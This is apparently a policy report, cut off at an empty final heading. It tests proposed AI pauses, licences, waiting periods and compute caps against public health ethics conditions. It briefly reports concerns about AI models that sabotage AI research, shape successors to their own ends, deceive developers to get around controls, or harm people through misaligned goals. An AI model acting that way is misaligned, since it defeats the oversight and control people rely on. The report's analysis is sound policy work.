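# Applying public health justification tests to restrictive AI safety measures

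## The conditions public health ethics sets for restricting liberty

Public health ethics deals with protecting the health of whole populations, and much of it concerns when a government may restrict people's liberty to do so. Writers in the field have drawn up conditions that a quarantine, vaccination mandate or closure must meet before it may override that liberty. The question here is whether the same conditions can be used to judge binding limits on artificial intelligence (AI), and where the comparison with disease control fails. Very little published work applies them to AI directly, so most conclusions about how well they fit are inferences from the health cases.

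A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in operations. A pause is a halt to building or releasing models, either for a fixed period or until developers meet some requirement. A licence is an official permission that a developer must hold before building or releasing a model. Restrictive AI measures are binding limits on building, releasing or using AI systems, such as pauses, licences and legal caps on training compute. Published advice and disclosure rules don't count as restrictive measures, because they leave the developer free to go ahead.

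### Why bedside ethics was not enough

Medical ethics developed around the relationship between a doctor and one patient. The patient has usually asked for help and can refuse what the doctor offers, so consent provides much of the moral justification for treatment. MacDonald writes in an introductory series on public health ethics that before about 2000, people mostly approached ethical questions in public health with the four principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Scholars hardly used the phrase "public health ethics", and MacDonald dates the separate field to the late 1990s.

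The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* identifies two features that distinguish the field from clinical ethics. First, public health aims to improve the health of a population, so officials set goals and measure results in aggregate, which can obscure the interests of individuals. Second, it relies heavily on government power. If too many people refuse a vaccine, the population loses herd immunity, the protection unvaccinated people have when most others are immune. A state can penalise refusal, while a doctor can only advise against it. *Ethics in Public Health* (2008), an editorial in the *Canadian Journal of Public Health*, adds that health programmes act on people who do not think of themselves as ill and have generally not asked for help. The editorial argues that a programme that may coerce people therefore has an extra obligation to produce results, and so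 to check whether it has.

Applying the conditions of public health ethics to AI assumes only that coercing some people to protect others requires the same kind of justification in both fields. This is a weaker claim than calling AI a public health problem, and it doesn't require AI to resemble a disease. People have called crime, war and income inequality public health problems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that the public may scrutinize officials' actions less when officials present their aims as health goals. According to the entry, this probably doesn't happen often, because health agencies more often have too little power than too much.

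### The five conditions

The best-known test in public health ethics comes from Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*. James Childress had set out the four principles of clinical ethics with Tom Beauchamp in 1979. The 2002 paper starts from a loose list of "general moral considerations", including producing benefits, preventing harms, distributing burdens fairly, respecting people's liberty and privacy, keeping promises, telling the truth and maintaining trust. Some of these give public health its purpose, while others limit what officials may do to achieve it.

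These considerations are presumptive, or *prima facie*, rather than absolute. An act that infringes one of them is wrong other things being equal, but may still be right all things considered. Childress and colleagues considered ranking the considerations in advance but decided against it, because they found it implausible that health always outweighs privacy or that liberty always outweighs health. The weights depend on the context, and the group did not believe anyone could devise an algorithm for resolving every conflict. They instead proposed a set of conditions for one common type of conflict, in which pursuing health benefits would infringe liberty, privacy or justice.

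The first condition is effectiveness. The people proposing a measure must show that it will probably achieve the protection they want from it. This standard is well short of proof, but a policy that restricts people and has little chance of reaching its goal is unjustified, however serious the disease.

Proportionality requires that a policy's probable benefits outweigh the liberties and other values it infringes and the harms it causes. This comparison includes everything good and bad about the policy, even effects unrelated to health, but the paper provides no common unit for measuring them.

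The necessity condition requires comparing a coercive measure with milder alternatives. A health department that wants people with tuberculosis to finish their treatment could offer them incentives or detain them until they are cured. If all else is equal, incentives have priority, even if detention would also work and do more good than harm. Anyone who prefers detention carries what Childress and colleagues call the burden of moral proof. They must believe in good faith that coercion is necessary and be able to support that belief with sound reasons. In many contexts, they do not have to try the milder measure first and show that it fails.

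The ten could not fully agree on the necessity condition. A note to the paper calls it probably the most controversial of the five, and some of the group thought the word "necessity" too strong. The group kept it because effectiveness and proportionality alone would amount to a purely utilitarian test, which any restriction would pass if its benefits outweighed its harms.

Least infringement applies to the details of a policy that has already passed the other tests. If the policy restricts liberty, officials should choose the least restrictive version. If it intrudes on confidentiality, they should disclose only the necessary information, and only to the people who need it. The paper concedes that one could read this condition as part of necessity, since a coercive measure must be necessary "in degree as well as in kind", and *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*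 examines how the two are related. For most purposes, they amount to a single requirement that no less burdensome measure would achieve the same goal equally well.

The last condition, public justification, requires officials to explain the infringement to the people they restrict and give moral reasons that those people could in principle accept. The condition can therefore hold even if a person under quarantine rejects the reasons. Childress and colleagues tie the duty to treating citizens as equals and to trust, which public health needs for practical reasons. They allow rare exceptions in which officials may withhold information for a time, such as for national security. They also describe a wider ideal of public accountability, in which officials seek the views of affected people while still developing a policy.

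The paper's longest worked example, screening, shows how much a verdict can depend on the facts. Childress and colleagues think testing a whole society for HIV fails the conditions, whether the tests are compulsory or voluntary. Compulsory testing of donated blood, organs, sperm and ova easily meets them. The contested case was compulsory testing of pregnant women, especially in "high risk" communities, which people had called for before doctors had any effective treatment to offer. Childress and colleagues thought that proposal met none of the five conditions. Researchers then established that the drug zidovudine (AZT) could interrupt transmission from mother to child. The case for some kind of screening became stronger because a positive result could now lead to treatment that protected the baby.

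The drug did not determine which kind of testing to use. Compulsory testing in high-risk communities was more efficient, while offering voluntary testing to every pregnant woman was better for liberty, privacy and justice. The conditions favour voluntary programmes over mandatory ones and selective programmes over universal ones, but only if the less restrictive programme will achieve the goal. These two preferences conflicted here because the voluntary option was also the universal one. The case is a typical example of the conflicts for which the authors said they had no algorithm.

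Childress and colleagues proposed that officials judge a new case by comparing it with one on which people already hold a fairly settled moral view, and asking which similarities and differences matter. The same procedure would apply to a restriction on AI, although they were writing about public health in the United States and did not claim to offer a universal code even there.

### What Upshur's principles add

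The Canadian physician Ross Upshur published a second set of principles in the same year: the harm principle, least restrictive means, reciprocity and transparency. They cover public health actions that infringe individual freedom, but not screening, health promotion or research, according to *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2016) by NCCHPP, a Canadian public health policy centre. Upshur applied the principles to Toronto's outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in *The Ethics of Quarantine* (2003).

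Two of Upshur's four principles overlap with those of Childress and colleagues. *The ethics of community water fluoridation*, a recent review that compares the lists, finds much overlap in meaning despite the different names. Upshur's other two principles, the harm principle and reciprocity, go beyond what Childress and colleagues include.

The harm principle comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which Mill argued that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. In Upshur's version, there must be clear and measurable harm to others if a disease or exposure goes unchecked. Anthrax is infectious and can kill, but quarantine for it is unjustifiable because it does not pass from person to person, so confining someone who has been near it protects nobody else.

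*Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* points out that for Mill, preventing harm is a necessary condition for justified coercion but may not be a sufficient one. Readers sometimes take him to have said it is enough. The article also cites the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who built a positive case for criminal prohibitions by adding that the law would probably be effective and that no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. These additions are close to the conditions of effectiveness and necessity.

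The principle is also easy to stretch. Childress and colleagues discuss laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets. Riding without one mostly endangers the rider, but if the cost to public funds and the distress of the rescue crew count as harm to others, hardly any restriction serves only the restricted person's own good. They conclude that an adverse effect on others must be significant enough to warrant overriding someone's liberty.

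Upshur argues that, under the principle of reciprocity, society owes help to people in quarantine because it asks them to do something for everyone else. This help includes adequate food and shelter, psychological support, accommodation from employers and protection against discrimination. People "should suffer no penalty" for meeting their obligations. The original principles also include compensation for burdens. Childress and colleagues count the fair distribution of burdens among their general considerations, but none of their five conditions requires a policy to support the people it restricts.

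The frameworks also disagree. The 2002 version of Upshur's principles, as NCCHPP quotes it, permits more coercive methods "only when less coercive methods have failed". Read literally, that is stricter than the burden of moral proof, which officials can meet by giving good reasons before anyone has tried the alternative. Upshur is more permissive about effectiveness. He deliberately leaves it off his list and calls it a double-edged sword, because officials who had to wait for evidence that quarantine works might let a preventable disease spread. He would rather they had to defend an unnecessary quarantine than a failure to act. So a measure whose effects nobody can yet demonstrate is easier to justify under Upshur's list, provided the harm it addresses is clear. If the harm itself is speculative, his first principle is the harder one to satisfy.

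Neither framework settles whether a restriction is justified. Meeting all four of Upshur's principles gives a *prima facie* justification, which other considerations can outweigh. Other writers have nonetheless found the principles useful outside infectious disease control. *Where the public health principles meet the individual* uses all four together to assess compulsory outpatient treatment in psychiatry.

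### The same tests in law

Courts had been ruling on such measures for a century before ethicists wrote their lists, and their tests were much less demanding. In 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the board of health ordered all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2 in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), reasoning that a community may defend itself against an epidemic as a person may defend themselves against attack.

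The justices made it hard to strike down a health law. A challenger had to show that the law had "no real or substantial relation" to its stated purpose, or that it was beyond question a plain invasion of constitutional rights. Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination was dangerous and often useless, but the justices replied that choosing between medical theories was a job for the legislature. They accepted that an order could be so arbitrary, or go so far beyond what safety reasonably required, that judges would have to step in. They also thought it would be cruel to force the vaccine on an adult whose health made it dangerous. The ruling therefore set a weak test of effectiveness and barely tested for necessity.

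The U.S. Supreme Court applied a very different standard in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the governor of New York limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones and 25 in "orange" ones, while businesses he classed as essential could admit as many as they liked. Because the order singled out worship, five of the nine justices applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and a measure narrowly tailored to it. They accepted without argument that the state had a compelling interest, but found that the order was not narrowly tailored. Most of the affected churches could seat at least 500 people and two could seat over 1,000, so the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building. There had also been no outbreak at the services in question. The majority suspended the limits while the case continued.

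Justice Gorsuch argued in a separate opinion that the two cases do not conflict. In his reading, the justices in 1905 applied the ordinary, undemanding test for the right Jacobson claimed, and Jacobson could in any case avoid the vaccine by paying a fine worth about $140 in 2020 money. Worship gets the demanding test because the Constitution expressly protects it.

Childress and colleagues noticed the resemblance between their conditions and strict scrutiny. A measure can therefore be lawful by the standard of 1905 and still fail the five conditions, because a legislature that passes over a milder alternative may satisfy a deferential court without meeting the burden of moral proof. The cases also suggest that how closely an American court would examine an AI licence or pause would depend a good deal on which right the restriction affected, and not only on the size of the danger.

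International human rights law has a general version of these conditions that applies beyond health. The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (United Nations, 1985), which a group of legal experts adopted in 1984, explain when a state may limit the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. A "necessary" limit must rest on a ground that the treaty recognises, respond to a pressing public or social need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The state may use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and it bears the burden of justifying the limit. People must also be able to challenge abuses and obtain a remedy.

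Public health is one of several recognised grounds for restricting liberty, alongside national security, public order, public safety and the rights of others. In April 2020 the UN human rights office restated the tests for pandemic measures in *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (OHCHR, 2020), and *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations* invokes the same principles for a treaty on computer crime. Burden of proof, proportionality and least restrictive means therefore do not depend on contagion or medicine, which is useful to anyone who wants to apply them to AI. A state defending a limit on AI would presumably appeal to public safety, which the Principles define as protection against danger to people's lives, physical integrity or safety, or against serious damage to their property.

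In their part on derogations, the Principles require that a measure address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger" and forbid acting on a mere apprehension of potential danger. In a derogation, a state suspends some of its treaty obligations because an emergency threatens the life of the nation. Ordinary limits on rights fall under the earlier part, which has no imminence requirement. The passage therefore does not apply to precautionary AI rules that limit rights without a derogation.

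### A quarantine order, condition by condition

Toronto's response to SARS in 2003 illustrates the method. Health officials asked people who had been exposed to the virus but had no symptoms to stay at home until it was clear whether they would fall ill. About 30,000 people went into quarantine. Upshur tested the policy against his four principles, and testing it against the five conditions as well requires only a little more evidence.

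Quarantine for SARS clearly met the harm principle, because the disease spread from person to person and was moving rapidly among health workers. Its effectiveness was harder to establish. Early in the outbreak nobody knew the cause, the incubation period or how the disease spread, so officials could say only that keeping exposed people apart would probably cut transmission. Later data gave this some support. Bondy, Russell and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario*, found that 267 patients who fell ill outside quarantine infected 52 others, about one for every five patients, while 65 who fell ill in quarantine infected 4, about one for every sixteen. These numbers are small, and a first simple analysis found no statistically significant effect. *Public perceptions of quarantine* reports that some critics still considered quarantine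 ineffective and inefficient.

Proportionality requires weighing those prevented infections against the burdens on the people quarantined. Hawryluck, Gold and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada*, report that these could be psychological, emotional and financial. They fell overwhelmingly on people who were never infected. If 65 patients fell ill in quarantine and some 30,000 people went through it, roughly 460 people stayed at home for each one who had the disease. Whether that is too many depends on how deadly the disease is and how far it would have spread, and officials in 2003 had to guess at both.

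Toronto did best on necessity and least infringement. Officials asked people to comply before compelling them. Cetron and Simone (2004), in *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox*, count 27 enforcement orders, and Upshur counts 22; on either count, fewer than one person in a thousand needed an order. Some health workers went into "work quarantine" instead of full confinement at home. For reciprocity, the city supplied masks, thermometers, food, financial assistance and psychosocial support. Public justification required officials to explain clearly why they were taking these measures and to give people a way to appeal.

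Upshur concluded that the quarantine was "likely justified" in the uncertainty of those first weeks. But he added that officials had a duty to keep narrowing the definition of exposure as they learned more about how SARS spread, so that nobody stayed in quarantine for a reason that no longer held.

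## The AI restrictions to be judged

Upshur could test Toronto's quarantine because its terms were clear. Calls to slow AI are often vaguer. They can refer to a law against training large models or to a company's own decision to postpone a product, which coerces nobody. To judge a restriction, we need to know whom it binds, what it forbids, how long it lasts, what ends it and who decides.

Three proposals come close to answering those questions, each applying at a different stage of a model's life. An international cap on training compute would limit how large a model anyone may build. A waiting period would stop a developer from using a new model straight away to help build the next one. A developer would also need a licence to release a model. None of the three proposals was law in early December 2026.

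### How the demand for restrictions grew

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful. When he wrote this in September 2026, many people inside the companies had already signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, published in late July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not call for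 an immediate halt. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) counted over 1,000 signatures in early August. The Office of Rep. Whitesides later counted more than 1,300, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes an international effort to pace the frontier as part of a wider set of policies. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them regulates AI seriously at home. The group's August proposals reverse this order, on the grounds that the United States could start alone and try to widen the arrangement later.

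### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei (2026) treats it as a matter of degree in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to keep companies away from that extreme.

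The limit is a waiting period, whose terms Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For an initial period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days", companies could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the proposal as one that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

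The rule restricts one use of a model. As worded, it would still let a company train, study and sell the model during the wait. The wait ends after a set number of days, and the company does not have to show that the model is safe, although the agency could extend the restriction. Someone would have to decide when a new model counts as "significantly" more capable and which research counts as improving future models.

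Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. According to Parekh, safety and security staff may use the model during those days. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

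This is a company policy, which Anthropic calls an experiment and can drop at any time. It therefore isn't a restrictive AI measure in the sense used here, so this report judges the 60-to-90-day rule that Amodei wants in law instead. Two other steps he announced that day are excluded for the same reason. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of building them, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay in pretraining.

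The speed limit is one of five elements in the law Amodei outlines:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
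- The waiting period would apply to models that are significantly more capable.
- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the testing element to include a government power to block both commercial releases and internal training or use, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret judgements. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other terms, under which states could mostly go further than the federal law, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

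Amodei does not want a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

Other versions of the waiting period are much longer. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should wait some months, "perhaps 9 months", after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. They argued that the lag would lengthen the period in which AI takes over AI research and delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or shape the next model to serve its own ends.

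Their paper describes three other ways to slow companies down. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. A looser rule would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research. The code and results of the safety work would be public, so a company would gain little by hiding ordinary research in it. The last option is a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, with outside assessors judging whether a company stays below it. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if officials ran it well, but also the most vulnerable to incompetence or abuse, because the assessments are subjective.

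### A licence before release

Three bills in Congress would give the US government power over the release of advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

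| Bill | Main sponsors | Central restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators, emergency halt orders and power to bound the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |
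| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Safety rules and outside verification, with power to block dangerous models | Introduced in July and since revised |

Of the three, only Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. A developer who needs a licence must wait for the regulator's approval, whereas if the government only has a power to block, the developer may go ahead until an official steps in. Neither existing state transparency laws nor the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires such a licence.

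Unlike a waiting period, a licence requirement also has no fixed length. It restricts a model until the regulator approves the model, which could take a week or never happen, depending on what the regulator asks for and how quickly it works. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models. Schiff presented the bill as part of a larger AI safety package in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

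The draft SAFE AI Act provides for government evaluators and lets officials order an emergency halt, but it would not rely on approval before release in the same way. It also includes the unusual power to limit the growth of capabilities, which could affect a developer's work long before it has anything to release. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would give the regulator time to prepare. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

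The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three and, according to Hashim and colleagues, the least prescriptive. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*) lists Obernolte as the member introducing it and states its purpose as federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

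Under that version, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to make the rules, register developers and receive their incident reports. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that developers must follow. The bill's licences would go to the independent organisations that check the developers, not to the models.

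The July version also defines "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, needed to run a copy), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control over a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a planned test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

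Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, because coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. Another supporter praised the July version for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". The version that Hashim and colleagues describe in December leaves stronger state laws in place.

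Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### An international cap on training compute

A compute cap would forbid training any model with more than a set number of operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out such a scheme, called the "Compute Pause Button", in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They aim to stop dangerous systems at the training stage, before there is a finished model to release, steal or lose control of. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

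The paper uses compute because regulators can measure it. Tests of a model come after it has been built, and they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The paper acknowledges that compute is only an indirect measure of danger, but developers need a great deal of it to train a frontier model and can estimate the amount in advance.

The paper cites 10²⁵ FLOP (total calculations) as an example of an initial ceiling for a training run, and 10²⁰ FLOPS (calculations per second) as an example of a limit on the size of a computing cluster. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ceiling would forbid another training run on that scale, even though companies passed this level years ago.

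A fixed ceiling would soon become outdated because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the ceiling regularly and that regulators should be able to change it quickly. The panel could use broad capability tests to decide when to adjust it, for example if a new model matched the previous best with fewer operations. They describe the halt as temporary.

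Enforcement would fall on many more people than the developers. The paper groups its mechanisms under three headings:

- **Hardware.** Manufacturers would build limits into the chips. A chip might stop counting out operations at a ceiling, need a fresh licence at intervals to keep working, or connect at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips.
- **Tracing.** An international registry would record where advanced chips are, sellers would check who their customers are, and each chip would have a record of everyone who had held it.
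- **Law.** Governments would control exports and limit how many chips manufacturers may produce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. A government writes the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can avoid paying, and auditors later check the accounts. Similarly, governments would set the compute limits. Chips and licences would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would search computing logs and supply chains for the rest. They acknowledge that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to use, and they do not assume that governments are willing to adopt the scheme. Existing US export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, but they don't cap the size of the model a buyer may train.

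Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose a stricter and more detailed version in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The institute's earlier work supplied most of the mechanisms in the Pause Button paper. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Lifland names it as one of two deals the US government could try to negotiate.

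The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the Pause Button's example threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal if monitored. The draft separately caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, since a developer could otherwise keep improving an old model. It also prohibits some research, including work on more efficient training methods that would let people build dangerous systems within the limits. The restrictions would last until AI development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

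Because the United States and China would not trust each other to comply, much of the draft deals with verification. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group below the limit could therefore break the cap only very slowly. No government has adopted either scheme.

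## The case that the conditions support strong AI restrictions

Toronto's officials confined thousands of people who never fell ill, because waiting for certainty could have let SARS spread. Supporters of strong limits on AI can reason in a similar way. No single author has taken the whole argument through the five conditions, but published work supplies most of its parts:

1. Frontier AI could cause grave, perhaps irreversible harm to very large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk.
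2. A state has a duty to protect people from grave threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
3. When a threat is that serious, the state may act before scientists are certain about it.
4. A binding limit on frontier models would probably reduce the threat, would prevent more harm than it causes, and would do so better than any milder measure.
5. The state may therefore impose that limit, provided it gives the people affected reasons they could in principle accept.

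Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict conduct that endangers people who haven't consented to the risk. A mountaineer accepts the danger of climbing, but someone in a country with no AI companies can't opt out of a catastrophe that a model built elsewhere might cause. Restrictions on AI would therefore protect third parties, so the state doesn't have to defend paternalism. Estimates of the danger vary widely, but this part of the argument requires only that a catastrophe be a credible possibility.

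Harm, duty and uncertainty together give a state reason to do something about AI, but they don't show that it should choose a pause over an audit. That choice depends on effectiveness, proportionality and necessity, which supporters have to establish separately for each measure.

### Health writers who have taken up AI

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by Federspiel and colleagues, an international group of doctors and public health experts, appeared in *BMJ Global Health* in May 2023. According to *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, the paper describes three threats from misused or unregulated AI: manipulation and surveillance, cheap autonomous weapons, and the loss of tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade. It also describes an all-encompassing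 threat from self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in theory could learn and perform the full range of human tasks. The press release's title suggests a halt to AI research in general, but *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a moratorium on self-improving AGI only.

Their reasoning was precautionary. Nobody had built such a system, and they wanted to stop work on it until governments had regulated it properly, because they believed time to avoid serious harm was running out. According to the news site Common Dreams, they also wanted decisions about AI to be "free of conflicts of interest" and protected from lobbying. These arguments are relevant to how serious the harm would be and whether to act early. They are weaker support for the claim that a moratorium is necessary, and most of the threats listed,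 such as surveillance and unemployment, would call for quite different remedies.

Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, divides the danger into misuse, such as engineering new pathogens, and misalignment, in which a system pursues its goals in ways that harm people. One of his examples is an AGI that tries to control infectious disease by imposing universal quarantine, which would be grossly disproportionate. He wants health professionals to form a coalition like the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, but he does not propose a particular restriction.

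Schmit and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance*, come closest to recommending the method discussed here. They argue that debates about AI still rely on bedside ethics, which emphasizes notice and individual consent, and that public health ethics is better suited to uses of AI that affect whole populations. Their main example is privacy, where the World Health Organization weighs the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance in its 2017 guidance on disease surveillance. They knew of no earlier deliberate attempt to develop AI governance from a public health perspective. A review they cite identified 78 themes across 638 voluntary AI frameworks, and none of the themes focused on public health.

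Yet Schmit and colleagues favoured starting with "soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary and quick to revise, rather than with strong restrictions. They drew on another public health idea, harm reduction, which holds that a workable measure that reduces harm is better than an ideal one that faces practical obstacles. Legislatures act slowly and AI changes fast, so a statute might soon block useful systems or miss dangerous ones. They admitted that enforcement is soft law's weak point and suggested tying the standards to binding law, as American regulators do when they rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals. A supporter of licensing could borrow that design, with a statute that requires approval before release and technical standards for approval that can change as models do.

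*From bans to recalls* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, goes further for one product, AI companion bots, which are chatbots that simulate human companionship. It attributes three layers of harm to them: missing guardrails, addictive design, and possible disruption of social skills, particularly in children. Legislators and advocates want to restrict such bots to protect children, and they call their proposals bans. Brookings would call them recalls, since they would take an unsafe product off the market until its maker redesigns it and proves it safe. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but Brookings thinks the mere existence of a power to mandate them makes companies test more carefully. That power would also protect a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one.

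These proposals do well on least infringement, because they cover one kind of bot and one group of users. Recalls would work less well for the most dangerous frontier models. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded, and a recall comes too late if the harm is irreversible. For those models, the relevant part of Brookings' framework is its central proposal, approval before sale, which resembles the licence in Schiff's bill.

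### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle permits action against a serious threat without scientific certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the principle's appeal partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, by which time it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. When a government faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it may not treat scientific uncertainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't specify what the government should do. A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form at the 1998 Wingspread conference. It calls for precautionary measures even when cause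 and effect is not fully established, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle precise with maximin, a decision rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose policy A is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in a second, while policy B is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects A because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, A is worth about 7 on average and B about 14.9, so following the rule would be absurd.

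Stephen Gardiner limits maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could turn out unacceptably badly, and the threats are realistic. Supporters of a pause can make a good case that the probabilities of AI outcomes can't be estimated reliably and that the worst outcome is unacceptable. They will find it harder to argue that people care little about what AI might add, such as new medicines, unless the pause merely postpones those gains. A pause in one country also doesn't guarantee a safe minimum if developers elsewhere continue.

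David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle fits the public health conditions better. It requires "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious. Resnik's criteria for a reasonable measure include effectiveness, proportionality to the threat and cost-effectiveness, so anyone who accepts this version must still test a restriction in much the same way as Childress and colleagues do. It lowers the standard of evidence for the danger, but supporters still have to show that the restriction would work.

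### What courts allow and require

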